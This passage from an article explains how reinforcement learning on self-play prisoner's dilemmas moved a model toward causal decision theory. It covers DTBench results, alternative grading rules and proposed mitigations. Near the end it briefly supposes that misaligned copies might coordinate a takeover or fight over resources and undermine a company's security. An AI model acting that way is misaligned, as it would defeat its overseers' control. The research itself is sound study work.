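which peaks at p = 9/16 with about 2.53. Always cooperating earns only 1. For a model that starts out cooperating nearly every time, some defection is therefore an improvement. But the ordinary slope is −1 − 8p, which is negative at every p, so training continues past the peak and again ends at the worst policy.

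### What changed outside the game

The researchers asked Kimi which decision theory is correct and sampled 1,000 answers. After training, it chose causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. Its other answers mostly favoured updateless decision theory or its close relative, functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a function that copies and predictors may also compute. Few of them favoured evidential decision theory itself.

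Kimi's answers changed more on a question that was more like the training game. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, its answer was yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

They also used DTBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems that Oesterheld and others described in a 2024 paper. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, Oesterheld wrote most of its 537 questions. The benchmark has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, such as what a given decision theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box, and some of those 130 describe a situation without naming any theory.

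On the 130 attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers changed from ones that agreed only with evidential decision theory to ones that agreed only with causal decision theory, and 2 changed the other way. The net change of 22 is about 32% of the questions on which Kimi's original answer agreed only with evidential decision theory. A shift this lopsided is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 several parties, and 3 were stag hunts, games in which cooperating is the better choice only if the others cooperate too. So the effect spread to problems that Kimi hadn't trained on. The last 3 questions were abstract, but so were the 2 on which Kimi's answers moved the other way. The evidence for a change in Kimi's abstract views therefore comes mainly from the question about its favourite theory.

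After training, Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability questions about the theories correctly. Its accuracy declined so little that the change was hard to distinguish from noise.

The new attitude also depended on how the researchers phrased the question. LessWrong is an internet forum where most users who discuss Newcomb's problem favour one-boxing. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the twin prisoner's dilemma, Kimi answered no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. In its reasoning, it seemed to come to agree with the forum that cooperation is rational. This is hard to reconcile with its answering, in 18 of 20 samples, that cooperation is irrational.

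The spread may occur because the update reinforces the whole answer, including the reasoning that led to the choice. This would make arguments that ignore the link between the copies more likely in other problems too. A commenter's simpler explanation is that people often associate causal decision theory with defecting in prisoner's dilemmas, so a model that has learned to defect may name that theory without having adopted it as a general way of reasoning. The market-stall answer from step 70 fits either explanation. Its reasoning relies on dominance and Nash equilibrium and doesn't mention causal decision theory.

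### How untrained models answer

Stronger models have so far tended to favour causal decision theory less. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite theory 100 times each, and both chose functional decision theory every time. Fable 5 also answered 98% of DTBench's capability questions correctly, so misunderstanding the theories probably doesn't explain its preference.

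If reinforcement learning favours causal reasoning, this trend needs an explanation. A developer of the benchmark thinks AI companies don't yet do much training in which copies with separate rewards play against each other. Another commenter suspects that models give the answer they expect the user to want, since people who bring up functional decision theory usually like it. DTBench doesn't show whether these models are updateless, because it only scores agreement with causal and evidential decision theory. Its developers want to add a separate measure of updatelessness.

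### Gradings that would favour cooperation

A different grading rule could make the same algorithm favour cooperation. The next table shows the scores for the earlier group of 12 cooperators and 4 defectors under four grading rules.

| Score for each answer | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 0.47 | 1.60 |
| Its own payoff plus the other player's | 1.73 | 0.80 |
| Its payoff against a copy that makes the same choice | 1 | 0 |
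| The average payoff of the whole group | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The second rule credits both copies with the total payoff. A pair gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so each cooperator adds 1 to the total. The value of cooperating minus that of defecting is therefore +1, which is the full slope. Since every answer in the group serves as both player and opponent, this has the same effect as crediting the predictor's draw in Newcomb's problem. The rule also works for the prompts that pay 10, where the difference is 9 − 16p, so training would push p towards 9/16 from either side.

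The third rule, suggested by a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, fixes the random draws so that both copies always choose the same action. This reverses the result by changing the game, because defectors then only meet defectors. But the rule also teaches the model to always cooperate when defecting against a cooperator gives a reward of 10. Against a copy that draws independently, a model that always cooperates gets a reward of 1 when it could get 2.53.

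The same commenter thought that dropping the baseline might also encourage cooperation, if the twin resembles the agent more closely in some training problems than in others. The agent would earn more in the problems where it cooperates, so the raw rewards would reinforce those choices more strongly. But in each problem, the average update depends only on which action earns more against the same twin. High rewards can't make an action more likely if the agent already takes it every time.

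The fourth rule gives every answer the same score, so subtracting the group's mean leaves every answer with a score of zero, and the program reinforces nothing. Scoring the group as a whole works only if the program compares several groups. Suppose one group has 12 cooperators and another, drawn from the same model, has 13, giving averages of 0.75 and 0.81. If the program reinforces every answer in the second group and discourages every answer in the first, cooperation becomes slightly more likely on average. The expected update then follows the full gradient, but it is noisy because the program also reinforces the defectors in the better group.

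An outer loop that compares whole models can have the same effect. Commenters suggested evolution strategies, which favour cooperation here if each noisy version of the weights plays against an exact copy of itself.

### What the grader looks at

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) shows, for a single decision, that the grading rule can also determine which decision theory an agent's action follows. An overseer scores the action by how much good it expects to have resulted, and the agent picks the action it expects to score highest. The agent and the overseer may follow different decision theories, so Oesterheld asks whose theory determines the action.

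Suppose the prizes in Newcomb's problem are $1,000 and $1,000,000, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent got and uses that as the score, the overseer's decision theory makes no difference. An evidential agent takes one box because it expects $900,000 from one and $101,000 from both, while a causal agent takes both.

Suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took and must estimate how much money it got. An evidential overseer gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. A causal overseer assumes the chance of a full box is the same in either case. If that chance is one half, the scores are 500,000 and 501,000. The agent's choice directly determines its expected score, so causal and evidential agents both choose whichever action scores higher under the overseer's theory.

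After the agent has chosen, causal and evidential theorists agree that a one-boxer probably has more money. If a causal overseer rewards the agent according to this accurate estimate, the agent learns to take one box, which the overseer considers irrational. To get the agent to take both boxes, the overseer has to use a less accurate estimate.

Kimi's grader computes payoffs from the other copies' actual answers, so it is like the overseer who sees the money. The way the learner itself compares actions then determines the result, and the policy gradient compares them with the copies held fixed.

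A grader could instead see one answer at a time and estimate its payoff. If it assumed that the copy had made the same choice, it would give 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, as in the third row of the table. GRPO would then reinforce cooperation without any change to the algorithm. But if the grader were given the model's cooperation rate of 75%, it could infer nothing more about the copy from the answer. It would give 0.5 for cooperating and 1.5 for defecting, whichever theory it followed. An evidential grader therefore rewards cooperation only if it is uncertain enough about how often the model cooperates.

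If designers want the overseer's theory to decide, Oesterheld recommends having the overseer assign rewards before it observes anything new about the world. This makes the rewards less accurate and may slow learning.

Oesterheld's proofs don't directly cover Kimi's case. They assume that the agent already has a model of the world and a decision theory, and don't establish which decision theory reinforcement learning algorithms follow. Bell and colleagues later studied that question for value learners. The proofs also exclude the purely logical link between two copies of a program, although Oesterheld expects the results to extend to it.

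### From the experiment to ordinary training

The Kimi researchers stress that they designed a very simple environment to make the effect easy to observe. They have no good estimate of how large it would be when training commercial models. Such training is unlikely to include plain prisoner's dilemmas against copies, but it may include far more interaction between models overall. The push towards causal reasoning could also be weaker and noisier there, and other training might easily override it. An earlier run, in which they kept changing the environments, gave broadly similar results. As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication.

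The researchers think that companies probably reward teams of copies for their joint result when training models to divide up a task. A commenter predicted that rewarding cooperation between copies would move models away from causal decision theory, by the same mechanism that moved Kimi towards it. Repeating the experiment with the pair's total payoff as the score would test this. If the endorsements moved away from causal decision theory, that would be evidence that Kimi's shift was caused by the choice the training rewards rather than by reinforcement learning in general.

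The researchers also propose mitigations, which they haven't tested. One is to instruct the model to pick the policy it would want every copy to follow, and then follow it. With a payoff of 2 for defecting against a cooperator, that policy always cooperates, so there are no defecting answers to reinforce. But with a payoff of 4, the best shared policy cooperates only 75% of the time, so the model has to defect in a quarter of its answers, and training reinforces those.

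The researchers present this as a way to defeat the mitigation in future tests, but half of their own prompts already have the same problem. When the payoff is 10, the best shared policy defects in 7 out of 16 answers. They suggest giving the model a random-number generator. A model that cooperates when the number is below 0.75 and defects otherwise behaves randomly overall, but its response to each number is fixed, so training has no variation in the model's own choices to act on.

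Another option is to tell the model during training to reason causally. The model might then associate this reasoning with the instruction and stop when the instruction is removed. The researchers warn that this could backfire if the instruction makes the model defect more often, so that training reinforces defection more, and the habit persists without the instruction.

They also don't assume causal reasoning is always harmful. Misaligned copies that reason causally might find it harder to coordinate some kinds of takeover. But they might also be more likely to fight each other over resources, which could undermine a company's internal security.
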